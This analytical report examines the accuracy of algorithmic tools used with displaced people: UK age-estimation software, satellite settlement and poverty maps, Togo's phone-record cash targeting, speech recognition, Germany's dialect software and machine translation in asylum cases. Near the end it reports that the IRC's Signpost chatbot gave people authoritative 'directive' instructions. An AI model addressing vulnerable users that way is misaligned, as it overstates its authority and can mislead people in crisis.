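Raising the cut-off from 18 to 24 reduces the total number of errors from 7,818 to 117. Both groups have fewer errors, and the difference between them shrinks from 2,978 children to 97. But the ratio between the two groups' errors grows, because a bell curve falls away faster further from its centre. The cut-off of 24 is further from the Eastern European average than from the other group's, so almost no Eastern European children remain above it.

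In this example, the gap between the groups is two years at every cut-off. A West African child facing a cut-off of 20 has the same risk as an Eastern European child facing a cut-off of 18. The growing ratio is therefore a weak argument for keeping the cut-off low, since that would harm thousands more West African children. But West Africans' share of the remaining errors does rise, from 69 per cent at a cut-off of 18 to 91 per cent at 24. An agency should publish both the number of errors and the ratio.

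With a higher cut-off, more adults pass as children. If the same model's estimates for 22-year-olds centre on 22, with the same spread, it places 5 per cent of them below 18 but 79 per cent below 24. The Home Office's evaluators warned that a cut-off of 25 would class a "large" number of adults as minors. Under present rules, though, officers can refer someone to social workers for a fuller assessment while treating them as a child. A higher cut-off would therefore mean more work for social workers and more adults temporarily housed with children.

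The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity, wants officers to dispute a person's claim to be a child only if the person looks over 25, which was Home Office policy from 2019 to 2021. Age estimation software also performs much better at that cut-off. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm in NIST's May 2026 results, from Dermalog, had a false positive rate of 1.7 per cent with a challenge age of 25. Cognitec ranked in the top five on some measures at that challenge age and had reduced its mean absolute error for East African women.

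Accuracy has also improved in general. The best algorithm in NIST's 2014 study had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years, and the best result on visa photographs is now 3.1 years. But NIST's visa photographs come from US consulates in Mexico, so this improvement may not carry over to a teenager from Eritrea.

### How often officers are wrong now

Officers without software also make many mistakes. Between July and December 2025, officers classed 1,885 people as adults at a first age assessment, and by April 2026 later assessments had found 326 of them, or 17 per cent, to be children. The true share is probably higher, because another 377 people were waiting for a decision. Among the 572 whose later assessments were complete, 57 per cent were found to be children. If the pending cases go the same way, the total will be about 540. The Helen Bamber Foundation's figure of up to 700 assumes that nearly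 everyone still waiting is a child.

The other 936 people had no further assessment on record. Some were surely adults who accepted the decision, while others may have been children who did not know how to challenge it.

Smaller samples give higher rates of children being mistaken for adults. Jha reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration reviewed 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. Human Trafficking Search's *94 children mistakenly sent to detention under UK-France migration scheme* reports that assessments found the person to be a child in 31 per cent of 304 age disputes under that scheme. Both samples consist of people whose ages were disputed or under review, so they cannot be used to estimate the error rate for all initial decisions.

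The official 17 per cent is the share of people classed as adults who were really children, so it cannot be compared directly with Cognitec's two thirds, which is the share of 16-year-olds whom the algorithm classed as adults. The official statistics do give a minimum for the share of children wrongly classed as adults. Of the 3,720 people they cover, 1,835 were not initially classed as adults. Even if all 1,835 were children, the first assessments wrongly classed 326 of 2,161 children, or 15 per cent, as adults. If all the pending cases are children too, the minimum rises to 28 per cent.

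With a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's rate on border photographs is more than four times the 15 per cent minimum for first assessments, so the software would probably do worse than officers at that setting. With a cut-off of 25, it might wrongly class far fewer children as adults but accept many more adults as children. Neither comparison is exact, because the groups differ in age and origin, and social workers can also be wrong.

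### Officers and software together

The Home Office does not propose to replace officers, so the estimate's effect on their decisions matters most. Suppose officers doubt the ages of 1,000 children and would wrongly class 150 of them as adults, while the software would class 60 per cent of the children as adults. If the officers' errors are unrelated to the software's, requiring both to agree before classing someone as an adult would reduce the number of errors from 150 to 90, while accepting either judgement would raise it to 660. In practice, officers and software would often misjudge the same mature-looking faces, which would make both the benefit and the harm smaller.

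A trial could measure how the software's estimate affects officers' decisions by having them record a decision before they see it and again afterwards. The number of children whom officers change from "child" to "adult" would show how much harm the software adds, provided that social workers later assess everyone in the trial without seeing the estimate.

Human Rights Watch doubts that an officer's formal control offers much protection. Its researcher Anna Bacciarelli told Lighthouse Reports, for *Asylum by Algorithm*, that people tend to trust a computer over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. In *UK Home Office should halt AI experiment on children seeking asylum* (2026), the organisation also asks how officers will take the results into account and how young people can contest them.

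The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium accepts that the software could help with initial decisions, but wants it independently validated before any use and insists that an estimate must never be the sole or deciding reason for treating someone as an adult. Other charities want the government to abandon the plan, according to The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026).

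The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an "assistive tool" that does not overrule human judgement, and that when someone's age is uncertain, officers will always treat them as a child until a further assessment. This would protect children if officers remained in doubt despite a high estimate, but much less if the estimate made them feel certain.

The plan has had little scientific scrutiny. The Home Office disbanded its advisory committee on age estimation in July 2025, days before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who had sat on the committee, called the technology "hideously inaccurate" and told The Independent that the department had turned down his offer to review its evaluation. The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to independently review its testing and trial reports. That review can find faults in the analysis,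 but it will provide little evidence about new arrivals unless the trials include enough of them.

In October 2026 the campaign group Foxglove said in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) that the Home Secretary was refusing to publish the plan's impact assessments. In November, Jha gave the same timetable as before, with testing through 2026 and use at the border in 2027. Jha also warned that the "assistive" label keeps the software outside most rules for high-risk AI, even though officers would use it before most applicants have spoken to a lawyer or social worker.

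## Directing aid with satellite images and phone records

Satellite images and phone records can include people missing from official registers. Agencies therefore use satellite images to find settlements and estimate how poor they are, and governments have used phone records to choose who receives cash. However, these methods depend on models that developers have mostly trained on settled populations.

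### Settlements missing from the map

To make a settlement map, software divides satellite images into small squares and classes each as built-up or not. Many population maps then spread a district's census total over the built-up squares. If the software classes a camp as bare ground, the map shows no people there, and the camp looks the same as empty land.

Van Den Hoek and Friedrich (2021), in *Satellite-Based Human Settlement Datasets Inadequately Detect Refugee Settlements*, tested four such datasets on 30 refugee settlements in Uganda that housed about 94 per cent of the country's refugees. They compared the datasets with 317,416 building outlines from Microsoft and OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit.

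They scored each dataset with four measures, including the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of squares marked as built-up that really are) and recall (the share of built-up squares that the map marks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a camp covers 10,000 squares, of which 1,000 contain buildings. A map marks 500 squares as built-up, 200 of them correctly. Its precision is 40 per cent, its recall is 20 per cent and its F1 is 0.27. But it also correctly leaves 8,700 empty squares unmarked, so its overall accuracy is 89 per cent. A blank map would have an accuracy of 90 per cent and an F1 of 0.

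For settlements founded before 2016, the median F1 was 0.24 in the paper's abstract and 0.26 in its results section. The makers of the four datasets reported accuracies of 85 to 99 per cent. One dataset, the World Settlement Footprint, marked no squares in eight of the 30 settlements.

The median F1 score for settlements founded in 2016 or later was only 0.16, partly because two of the datasets used images mostly taken before 2016. Old images don't fully explain the gaps, since the datasets also had patchy coverage of Kyangwali and Oruchinga, which were founded in 1960 and 1961.

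The dwellings' small size is one likely cause. The median dwelling covered 25 square metres, so it would fill only a quarter of a 10-metre pixel in the coarser images, with soil and plants making up the rest. Mud and thatch also look like the ground around them. Developers usually train and test their software on towns, and none of the four datasets had a separate accuracy figure for refugee settlements. The datasets agreed mostly on dense groups of large buildings, which were probably offices rather than homes.

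The GRID3 dataset did much better at finding people. In the older settlements it covered a median of 97 per cent of the building area, but its F1 was only 0.38 because it outlines whole settlements, including the open ground between houses. For an agency that wants to avoid missing anyone, recall matters more than F1. GRID3 included every square that the other three datasets marked, so combining all four would not have found any more homes than GRID3 alone.

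The reference outlines had gaps too, so some of the "false alarms" may have been real houses.

### What newer maps have changed

The maps tested in Uganda were made largely from images that are now around a decade old. Google has since released Open Buildings, which outlines individual buildings in high-resolution images. In *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets*, Sekara, Martini and colleagues (2024) compared Open Buildings with GRID3 and a map from Meta across 42 African countries.

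The study measured the overlap between two maps as the number of squares both marked as settled, divided by the number that at least one marked. If two maps each mark 100 squares and have 60 in common, the overlap is 60 / 140, or 43 per cent. The average across the 42 countries was also 43 per cent. The overlap ranged from 23 per cent in Somalia to 62 per cent in Lesotho, and it tended to be lower in less developed regions. In Mozambique it was 87 per cent in the capital but 12 per cent in Cabo Delgado, the poorest region.

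Some of this disagreement arises from definitions, because a map of whole settlements always marks more squares than a map of buildings. In Rwanda, the overlap was 57 per cent, close to the maximum of 64 per cent possible given how many squares each map marked. In Madagascar, it was 31 per cent out of a possible 56, so the maps also disagreed about where people lived.

Sekara and colleagues did not test the maps on camps, and two maps can match and both be wrong. Still, an agency can compare maps without knowing whether either is correct, and send someone to check the places marked on only one.

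Software can find camp shelters much more reliably when its training data includes them. In *Mapping Reduced Accessibility to WASH Facilities in Rohingya Refugee Camps*, Ahn, Suh and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sub-metre resolution images and shelter outlines that humanitarian mappers had drawn by hand in Bangladesh. It reached an F1 score of 0.76, while an older type of model previously used for refugee shelters reached 0.72 in the same comparison, so sharp images and relevant training data probably matter more than the newest algorithm. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Uganda because the images, camps and scoring differ.

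Even a perfect map of shelters does not show how many people live in them. Ahn and colleagues found that the total shelter area in the Rohingya camps levelled off after 2020 while the population kept growing, so living space fell from 8.5 square metres per person in 2020 to 7.3 in 2025. An agency that estimated need from shelter area alone would have missed the population growth.

### A poverty model that failed on displaced people

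Satellite images can also help estimate how poor an area is. Engineers train a model on images of places where surveyors have interviewed households, and it learns which visible features, such as roads, buildings, farmland and lights at night, go with higher or lower living standards. It can then estimate living standards in places that nobody has surveyed.

In *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (2026), Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues from UNHCR, Chalmers University in Sweden and the World Bank tested whether such a model works for displaced people. They started with a model trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries between 1990 and 2020. These surveys represent general populations and largely leave out refugees.

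The researchers used interview data from about 18,000 households in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia, including refugees, internally displaced people, returnees and host communities. They combined answers about housing, possessions, services, food and land into an index from 0 (poorest) to 100, then averaged the scores within squares 6.72 km wide, which gave 608 squares with at least five households each.

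They first applied the model unchanged, then fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller set of data from the new setting. The layers that detect basic patterns in an image stayed mostly the same, while the later layers and the final prediction step changed to fit the new surveys.

| | R² before fine-tuning | R² after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 0.08 | 0.62 | 11.4 points | 3.6 points |
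| Zambia | −0.49 | 0.44 | 8.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Cameroon | 0.05 | 0.28 | 7.0 points | 5.5 points |

R² compares a model with someone who knows only the average and guesses it for every place:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the guesser's squared errors).

Suppose three areas have true scores of 10, 20 and 30. Guessing 20 for all of them gives squared errors of 100, 0 and 100, which total 200, so R² is 0. A model that predicts 12, 20 and 28 has squared errors totaling 8 and an R² of 0.96. A model that predicts 28, 30 and 32 has squared errors totaling 428 and an R² of −1.14, although it ranks the areas correctly.

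The unchanged model failed in much the same way as the last of these. Its predictions bunched near the average of its original training data (a warning sign discussed later), but the displaced people's actual scores were mostly lower. In Zambia, guessing the local average would have been better than using the model. A buyer could not have foreseen this from the model's earlier results. The same type of model had an R² of 0.72 when tested on general populations in countries left out of its training.

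Fine-tuning raised R² in South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia higher than correcting the scale of the model's predictions could have. Shifting and stretching predictions can raise R² to at most the square of their correlation with the true scores. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.33, 0.41 and 0.21, so the highest possible R² would have been 0.11, 0.17 and 0.04. The gains beyond these limits suggest that the link between what the images show and how people live is different in displacement settings, as in the earlier example of the agency that gave every family a metal roof.

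However, the table does not show the effect of fine-tuning alone. The researchers also added data on buildings, partly from Open Buildings, which the original model did not use. The two tests in South Sudan also cannot have covered the same scores. Dividing the mean squared error by 1 − R² gives the variance of the true scores, which was about 230 in the test before fine-tuning and 43 in the test after it. Some of the fall in the average error there, from 11.4 to 3.6 points, therefore comes from testing on places that were more alike.

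### How hard the test was

The researchers divided each country into four separate regions rather than splitting the squares at random. In one round, for example, they trained the model on two regions of each country, used a third to choose the best version, and kept the fourth only for testing. Neighbouring areas tend to look alike and be about equally poor. With a random split, many test squares would have been next to training squares, and the model could have scored well by recognising the neighbourhood.

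This is a demanding test, and agencies should ask for one like it. But every round included training data from all three countries, so the results show what to expect in an unsurveyed region of a surveyed country. For a country with no displacement survey, the results before fine-tuning may be the better guide.

Ndung'u and colleagues point to South Sudan's larger sample to explain its higher R². The survey questions may also have contributed. Two thirds of the households in its sample came from a survey that did not ask about possessions, so their index relied more on housing and services, which may be easier to judge from satellite images than whether a family owns a radio.

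In the study's headline result, the model explained 66 per cent of the variation (an R² of 0.66) in squares that overlap a camp, compared with 41 per cent elsewhere. Both figures pool the three countries, so part of the model's score could come from distinguishing one country from another. The 66 per cent is higher than the result for any single country.

### What a square of 45 square kilometres can show

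A square 6.72 km wide covers about 45 square kilometres. The median refugee settlement in the Ugandan study covered 4 square kilometres, so it would take up less than a tenth of one square. The researchers acknowledge that the "camp" results are for camps mixed with the villages around them. If a poor camp is next to a better-off town, the model could estimate the square's average correctly without providing a useful estimate for the camp.

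The model's estimates also could not reliably show which of three Zambian camps was poorest. In surveys, the average index was 17.3 in Mayukwayukwa, 17.6 in Meheba and 15.9 in Mantapala, a range of less than two points, while the model's average error in squares that overlap a camp was 4.4 points. The index varied far more among households within each camp, with standard deviations of 6 to 10 points. Most of the differences in need were between households in the same camp, and a single estimate for the whole area cannot show them.

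The fine-tuned model still made the poorest areas look better off than they were and the better-off areas look poorer. This does little harm if an agency ranks areas and starts with the lowest. But if the agency helps every area below a fixed score, some of the poorest could score too high to qualify.

### Projections that nobody has checked

Surveys of displaced people are often years apart, so Ndung'u and colleagues want to use new satellite images to fill the gaps. They ran the fine-tuned model on images of South Sudan from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The average predicted index fell by 5.9 points, or 27 per cent, over the two years.

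They say this is consistent with the effects of the war in neighbouring Sudan, but that the projections are unvalidated. The consistency is weak evidence, because anyone following the news would have expected conditions to get worse. The model would be useful if it could show where they got worse, but no survey has yet returned to the same places to check. The model learned from differences between places, and the features that distinguish a poor district from a richer one may not change when a district becomes poorer. A drier year could also change how the whole country looks in the images, and averaging over many squares would not remove the resulting error, because they would all share it.

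The researchers recommend using the estimates to decide where to send surveyors, not as official poverty figures. The evidence supports that use, provided that surveyors also occasionally visit areas the model rates as better off. Otherwise, they will not find hardship that the model missed.

### Choosing recipients from phone records in Togo

Satellite images can rank areas, but someone still has to decide which people in them receive money. Togo faced this problem in 2020, when its government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people affected by the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not cover wealth. People applied by dialling a code on a mobile phone and received money through their phone accounts.

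Novissi first paid informal workers in and around the capital, using the occupations listed in the voter register. The government and the charity GiveDirectly then wanted to reach the rural poor, but had enough money for only 29 per cent of those who registered in the eligible areas. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped to choose the recipients.

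The researchers used a satellite-based wealth map to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Interviewers phoned a sample of subscribers who seemed to live there and completed 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's daily consumption with a proxy means test, a formula based on 12 facts such as what the household owns.

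The phone companies supplied records of when, where and with whom each subscriber had communicated, but not the content. The records also covered mobile data and mobile money. The researchers turned them into roughly a thousand measures per person, such as the share of calls made at night or the number of phone masts used. An algorithm learned from the people interviewed which patterns went with low consumption, then estimated every subscriber's consumption. Those with the lowest estimates were eligible.

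Much of the information came from where people made their calls. Estimates based only on call locations had a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy means test, compared with 0.41 for the full version. This could be a problem for displaced people, whose recent calls may come from a district where they own nothing or from the one they fled. The study did not report results for displaced people.

### How many poor people the phone scores missed

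The researchers compared several ways of choosing 29 per cent of the phone users in the survey. A method's exclusion error is the share of the poorest 29 per cent that it left out.

| Method | Exclusion error |
|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
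| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal workers first, Novissi's original rule | 78% |

The phone method was the best of those available, but it still missed 53 per cent of the poorest people. Because it chose exactly as many people as there were in the poorest group, 53 per cent of those it chose were also outside that group. Novissi's original rule was designed for city workers who had lost their income in the lockdown. It did worse than a lottery in these rural areas, where many of the poorest people are farmers.

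The researchers measured these errors against the proxy means test, which is itself an estimate and explained only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. Some errors attributed to the phone method may therefore be errors in the test. In a simulated national programme, for which the researchers had detailed records of household consumption, the phone method's exclusion error was 50 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the proxy means test. Using the test in practice would have required information on every household in the country, which Togo did not have.

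The researchers also checked whether the phone method treated some groups worse than others. They found that it was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and that it did not significantly exclude particular ethnic groups. But the check included only households with phone records. In rural Togo, 71 per cent of men owned a phone but only 33 per cent of women did, so most of the disadvantage for women arose before the algorithm scored anybody. The check did not cover nationality or displacement.

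### When people's circumstances change

The survey that trained the Novissi model ended just before the rural payments began. Aiken and colleagues tested how well the method would have worked with information about 18 months old. With current data, it found 51 per cent of the poorest people in this part of the sample. An old model found 46 per cent when applied to new phone records and 44 per cent when applied to old ones. Choosing the poorest prefectures would have found 43 per cent, so using both an old model and old records removed nearly all the benefit of phone data.

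In the 2020 survey, 21 per cent of the phone numbers had not been in use in 2019, so their owners could not have received a score based on old records. Refugees who buy a local SIM card after crossing a border would have the same problem even if the government's data were up to date.

The 2022 paper suggested that phone records might one day identify people whose consumption had suddenly fallen, which would be useful after a disaster. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023) give reason to doubt this in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, a later trial of 49,083 people who qualified for the rural programme. The programme paid a random 27,673 of them about $14 a month for five months, and paid the others later.

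Phone interviews with 9,511 of these people showed that the money had slightly improved food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic position, by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. Estimates from the phone records did not reproduce these results. The records still predicted the proxy means test about as well as in earlier studies, but were much worse at predicting food security or mental health.

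The trial was a hard test because the effects were small and everyone in it was poor. Losing a home and a job is a much bigger change than gaining $14 a month, and phone records might reveal it, but nobody in Togo tested that. A family that fled a city last month could still have half a year of records showing regular calls and mobile payments, and a model trained on settled people might class them as comfortably off.

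### Six ways to miss a payment

A poor person could miss out on the money at several steps, the last of which was selection by the algorithm. Aiken and colleagues identify six sources of exclusion and estimate the share of people who get past each one.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | Estimates in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Have a voter ID | 87% | 83–98% |
| Have a phone | 65% | 50–85% |
| Have used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 73% | 72–97% |
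| Try to register | 40% | 35–46% |
| Complete the registration | 72% | 72% |
| Be correctly selected by the algorithm | 47% | 47% |

If the steps were independent, the share of poor people who received the money would be

0.87 × 0.65 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47 ≈ 0.06.

Only about 6 per cent of the poor would be paid. Using the lowest estimate at every step gives about 4 per cent, and using the highest gives about 13 per cent.

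This calculation overstates the loss because the same people often fail at several steps. Someone without a voter ID may also have no phone, and the calculation counts that person twice. The 40 per cent who tried to register is a share of all registered voters in the eligible areas, including those without phones, so multiplying by the 65 per cent who own a phone removes many people without phones a second time. Leaving out the phone step raises the result from 6 to 9 per cent.

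A better method is to follow the same people through every step. The researchers did this with the poorest 29 per cent of their phone survey, but only for the four steps other than phone use, because everyone in the survey was an active phone user. The table compares the two methods for those four steps, starting with 1,000 poor people.

| Still included after each step | Multiplying separate shares | Following the same people |
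|---|---|---|
| Have a voter ID | 870 | 998 |
| Try to register | 348 | 604 |
| Complete the registration | 251 | 475 |
| Are selected by the algorithm | 118 | 288 |

The number who reach the end more than doubles when the same people are followed throughout. Nearly all the poor phone users had a voter ID, and they were more likely to try to register than voters in general. The algorithm also identified 61 per cent of the poor people who had registered, compared with 47 per cent of all poor phone users. This could be because the poor people who register happen to be those whose phone use the algorithm associates with poverty.

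An estimate for all poor people must also account for the phone requirements. At the rural phone ownership rate of 50 per cent, and with 73 per cent of SIM cards recently used, about 10 per cent of the poor would be paid. If the 85 per cent of people in households with a phone could all use it to register, and 97 per cent of SIM cards had recent records, the figure would be about 24 per cent. The true figure is probably between these, so the simple multiplication was too pessimistic, but most poor people in the eligible areas still received nothing.

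Of the 1,000 poor phone users, 394 had a voter ID but never tried to register, 129 tried but did not complete the form, and the algorithm wrongly rejected 187. An algorithm that made no mistakes would have selected at most 475 of the 1,000, up from 288. Simplifying registration, which took four attempts on average, and telling more people about the programme could have helped many of the rest, but the government would have needed a larger budget to pay them all.

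These figures greatly understate how much the voter ID requirement matters for refugees and stateless people. Voter registers normally list only citizens, and the 87 per cent is a share of adults eligible to vote. It therefore leaves out people who were not eligible, and they could not have registered for Novissi however poor they were or however often they used their phones.

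## Serving displaced people through speech tools, translation and chatbots

People applied to Novissi by filling in a fixed form on their phones. Aid agencies also want people to be able to ask questions in their own words and get answers in their own language. This can involve machine translation, speech recognition (which turns a recording into text) or a large language model (LLM). An LLM, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. All three learn from existing text or recordings, and many displaced people speak languages that have little of either.

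### How software handles a language with little data

A service that accepts several languages must first identify which one a person is using. The script may not be enough to tell, since Tigrinya, which many Eritrean refugees speak, shares its script with Amharic, and Rohingya is written in several scripts. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) cites research on telling related languages apart and on identifying Tigrinya dialects. A wrong guess can cause errors in every later step. In MBZUAI's *How dialectal pretraining improves Arabic automatic speech recognition*, a speech model did better when it inferred the speaker's dialect than when researchers specified it, possibly because some of their labels were wrong.

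An LLM splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed list. Developers build the list from the most common strings in their training text, so a common English word is usually a single token. A word in a language that is rare in that text may be split into letters or even bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each Tigrinya letter takes up three bytes, so a five-letter word could need as many as 15 tokens. Longer sequences take more computation to process, and each token carries little of the word's meaning.

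Developers can partly make up for missing data by training one model on many languages, so that it learns the sounds and patterns they share, and then fine-tuning it on the few recordings available in the target language. In the MBZUAI tests, multilingual training cut errors by more than 10 percentage points when speakers switched between languages, but it slightly worsened results on standard Arabic and caused interference between dialects. *BuzzASR* (2026) instead uses more than 100 separate models, each for a single language.

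The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

On clearly read English, good systems have a word error rate (WER) below 5 per cent. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's Whisper model on 13 languages, including Kinyarwanda, which many Congolese refugees speak. For Kinyarwanda, the WER was 100 per cent, or as many errors as words, after one hour of training recordings, and still 32 per cent after 200 hours. If errors were independent, a system would transcribe a ten-word question without error 60 per cent of the time at a WER of 5 per cent, but only 2 per cent at a WER of 32 per cent.

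Most of the improvement came in the first 50 hours of recordings, so a modest amount of recording can help a lot. But the word error rate for Ewe, a West African language, stayed above 30 per cent even after 100 hours, and Kinyarwanda did badly although the benchmark lists it among the languages in Whisper's original training. A supplier's list of supported languages is weak evidence that a tool works well in them. Omnilingual ASR, a 2025 model that *BuzzASR* cites, covers more than 1,600 languages, but an agency still needs the word error rate for its own callers' language and phone lines.

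Users may not notice the errors, because these models tend to produce likely sequences of words. When a recording is unclear or a question is unusual, the most likely output may be a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

### Germany's dialect recognition software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) uses speech analysis software to check where asylum seekers come from. It introduced the software in 2017, after large numbers of people arrived in 2015 and 2016. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research also points to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian.

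The Dialect Identification Assistance System (DIAS) is for asylum applicants over 14 whose identity papers are missing or suspect. Applicants describe a picture over the phone in their mother tongue for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with a statistical model of each dialect and returns probabilities, such as 85 per cent Gulf Arabic and 10 per cent Levantine. If the result does not fit the applicant's account, officials can ask more pointed questions at the hearing.

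BAMF says the result is only one clue among many. But Juliane Beck points out in *Where Are You Really From?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that a person's dialect is often the only reliable evidence of origin apart from their own statements, so the result may still decide the case.

The German government's August 2022 answer to parliament, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, gives the number of recordings used to train the dialect recognition software at the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees and the share of test recordings the software recognised correctly.

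| Dialect or language | Training recordings | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 | about 85% for all Arabic dialects together |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 | |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 | |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 | |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 | |
| Farsi | 1,759 | 73% for Farsi and Dari together |
| Dari | 614 | |
| Pashto | 5,404 | 78% |

The Arabic rate had risen to 87 per cent by late 2023, according to a second answer from the Bundesregierung, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. The government says there is no "error rate", because it treats the result as a clue rather than proof. That is a poor reason, because a clue's value depends on how often it is wrong.

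The software had no separate model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic. In the first half of 2022, its reports did not support the stated origin of 71 per cent of applicants from Sudan and 72 per cent of those from Yemen, compared with 3 per cent of those from Morocco. The Yemeni figure had been 9 per cent in 2021. The government did not explain the increase, but a change in the software, or in how staff recorded its results, seems more likely than a sudden wave of false claims.

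Levantine Arabic had the most training recordings, yet the reports failed to support the claimed origins of 29 per cent of Syrians. Some may have lied, but others may have come from eastern Syria, where speech is closer to Iraqi Arabic. Beck warns that the software is least reliable for people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people whose speech has changed during years of migration. The reports also failed to support the claims of 27 per cent of people recorded as stateless. A dialect can at best indicate where someone learned to speak, not whether any state considers them its national.

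To estimate how often a flagged person is telling the truth, suppose that 10,000 applicants take the test, that 8 per cent of them lie about their origin, and that the software flags 87 per cent of the false claims and 13 per cent of the true ones.

| | Applicants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 9,200 | 1,196 |
| Lying | 800 | 696 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,892 |

Of the people flagged in this example, 63 per cent are telling the truth. The software flags 19 per cent of all applicants, which matches the official share for the first half of 2023. The true share of truthful people among those flagged could be higher, because the software would miss many false claims in which the real and claimed origins share a dialect. A Lebanese person who claims to be Syrian, for example, speaks Levantine Arabic either way. The share could also be lower, because a misidentified dialect does not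 always contradict someone's story, so the software may flag fewer than 13 per cent of truthful people.

An applicant can dispute the result at the hearing. If serious doubts remain, BAMF can order a separate language analysis of a new recording, but it does so only in exceptional cases and keeps no count of them.

Use of BAMF's dialect recognition software grew from 9,923 tests in 2020 to 29,632 in 2022, with another 22,947 in the first half of 2023. BAMF added Farsi, Dari and Pashto in July 2022. Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplied most of the training recordings. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* quotes him as saying that drawing clear lines between the three was "probably pretty much hopeless", though he is not a specialist in them. BAMF dropped Pashto in April 2023 but kept Farsi and Dari, which had a lower recognition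 rate.

As of June 2026, BAMF was still using the software for five Arabic dialects, Farsi and Dari. Beck reports that BAMF last properly checked the training data in 2023, and that an outside evaluation from 2024 remains unpublished. The interior ministry has drafted a law on AI in migration administration (Bundesministerium des Innern, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung*, 2026). Parliament could ask for the evaluation before it votes on the draft.

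### Translation errors in asylum cases

An Afghan woman told US officials that she had gone through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A court rejected her asylum claim because the accounts did not match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, later checked the documents and found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we". A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database dates Mirkhail's discovery to 2020 and gives the woman's language as Pashto. An OPB television interview about what appears to be the same case gives the language as Dari.

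Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* confirms the mistranslation and the rejection. It also describes a survivor of domestic violence who said she had been abused by "mi jefe". Many Spanish speakers use this phrase, which literally means "my boss", for their father, so a literal translation would be fluent but name the wrong abuser.

These cases show how a small translation error can damage an asylum claim, but not how often this happens. In The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), the founder of Respond Crisis Translation spoke of "countless examples" of such errors. The organisation had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications by September 2023, but nobody has published how many of them had been machine-translated or how many contained a serious error. People also tend to seek help from such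 an organisation after something has gone wrong, so its clients are not a random sample. The tools have also changed since 2023.

A general accuracy score would not fill this gap. Suppose a 1,000-word statement contains 30 uses of "I", and the software changes them all to "we" but gets everything else right. It has translated 97 per cent of the words correctly, but the translated statement contradicts what the applicant said in the interview. A useful test would have qualified translators count errors in who did what, when and where, and would report the share of statements with at least one such error.

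The test should include human interpreters, because they make serious mistakes too. Public Law Project's *Cultural Linguistic and Procedural Barriers* (2026) found dialect and interpretation errors that changed the outcomes of UK asylum cases.

Restrictions on governments' use of AI would not prevent all these errors. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that OpenAI pointed to its ban on using its models for high-risk government decisions, including decisions on asylum. But that ban does not cover applicants who paste their own statements into a translation app because they cannot afford a translator.

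### Signpost's chatbot

The International Rescue Committee (IRC) runs Signpost, a network of websites and social media channels that has given information to more than 20 million people in crises since 2015. Staff also answer individual questions, which is hard to do on a large scale. By November 2024, Signpost was piloting AI in 11 languages in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Associated Press in the Taipei Times, 2024). The AI drafted answers, software checked them against a list of rules, and a staff member had to review them before they could safely be sent.

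Signpost's protection, product and development teams chose four standards for a good answer. It should use supportive language suited to someone who may have experienced trauma, address the person's own question clearly, avoid harm, and be honest about what the service can do. The teams chose the last standard because protection officers noticed the chatbot telling people in an authoritative tone to take action, which the officers called "directive language".

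The teams considered making accuracy a separate standard but decided against it because the four they had chosen already partly covered it. An answer could therefore be kind, clear and modest but give the wrong deadline for an appeal.

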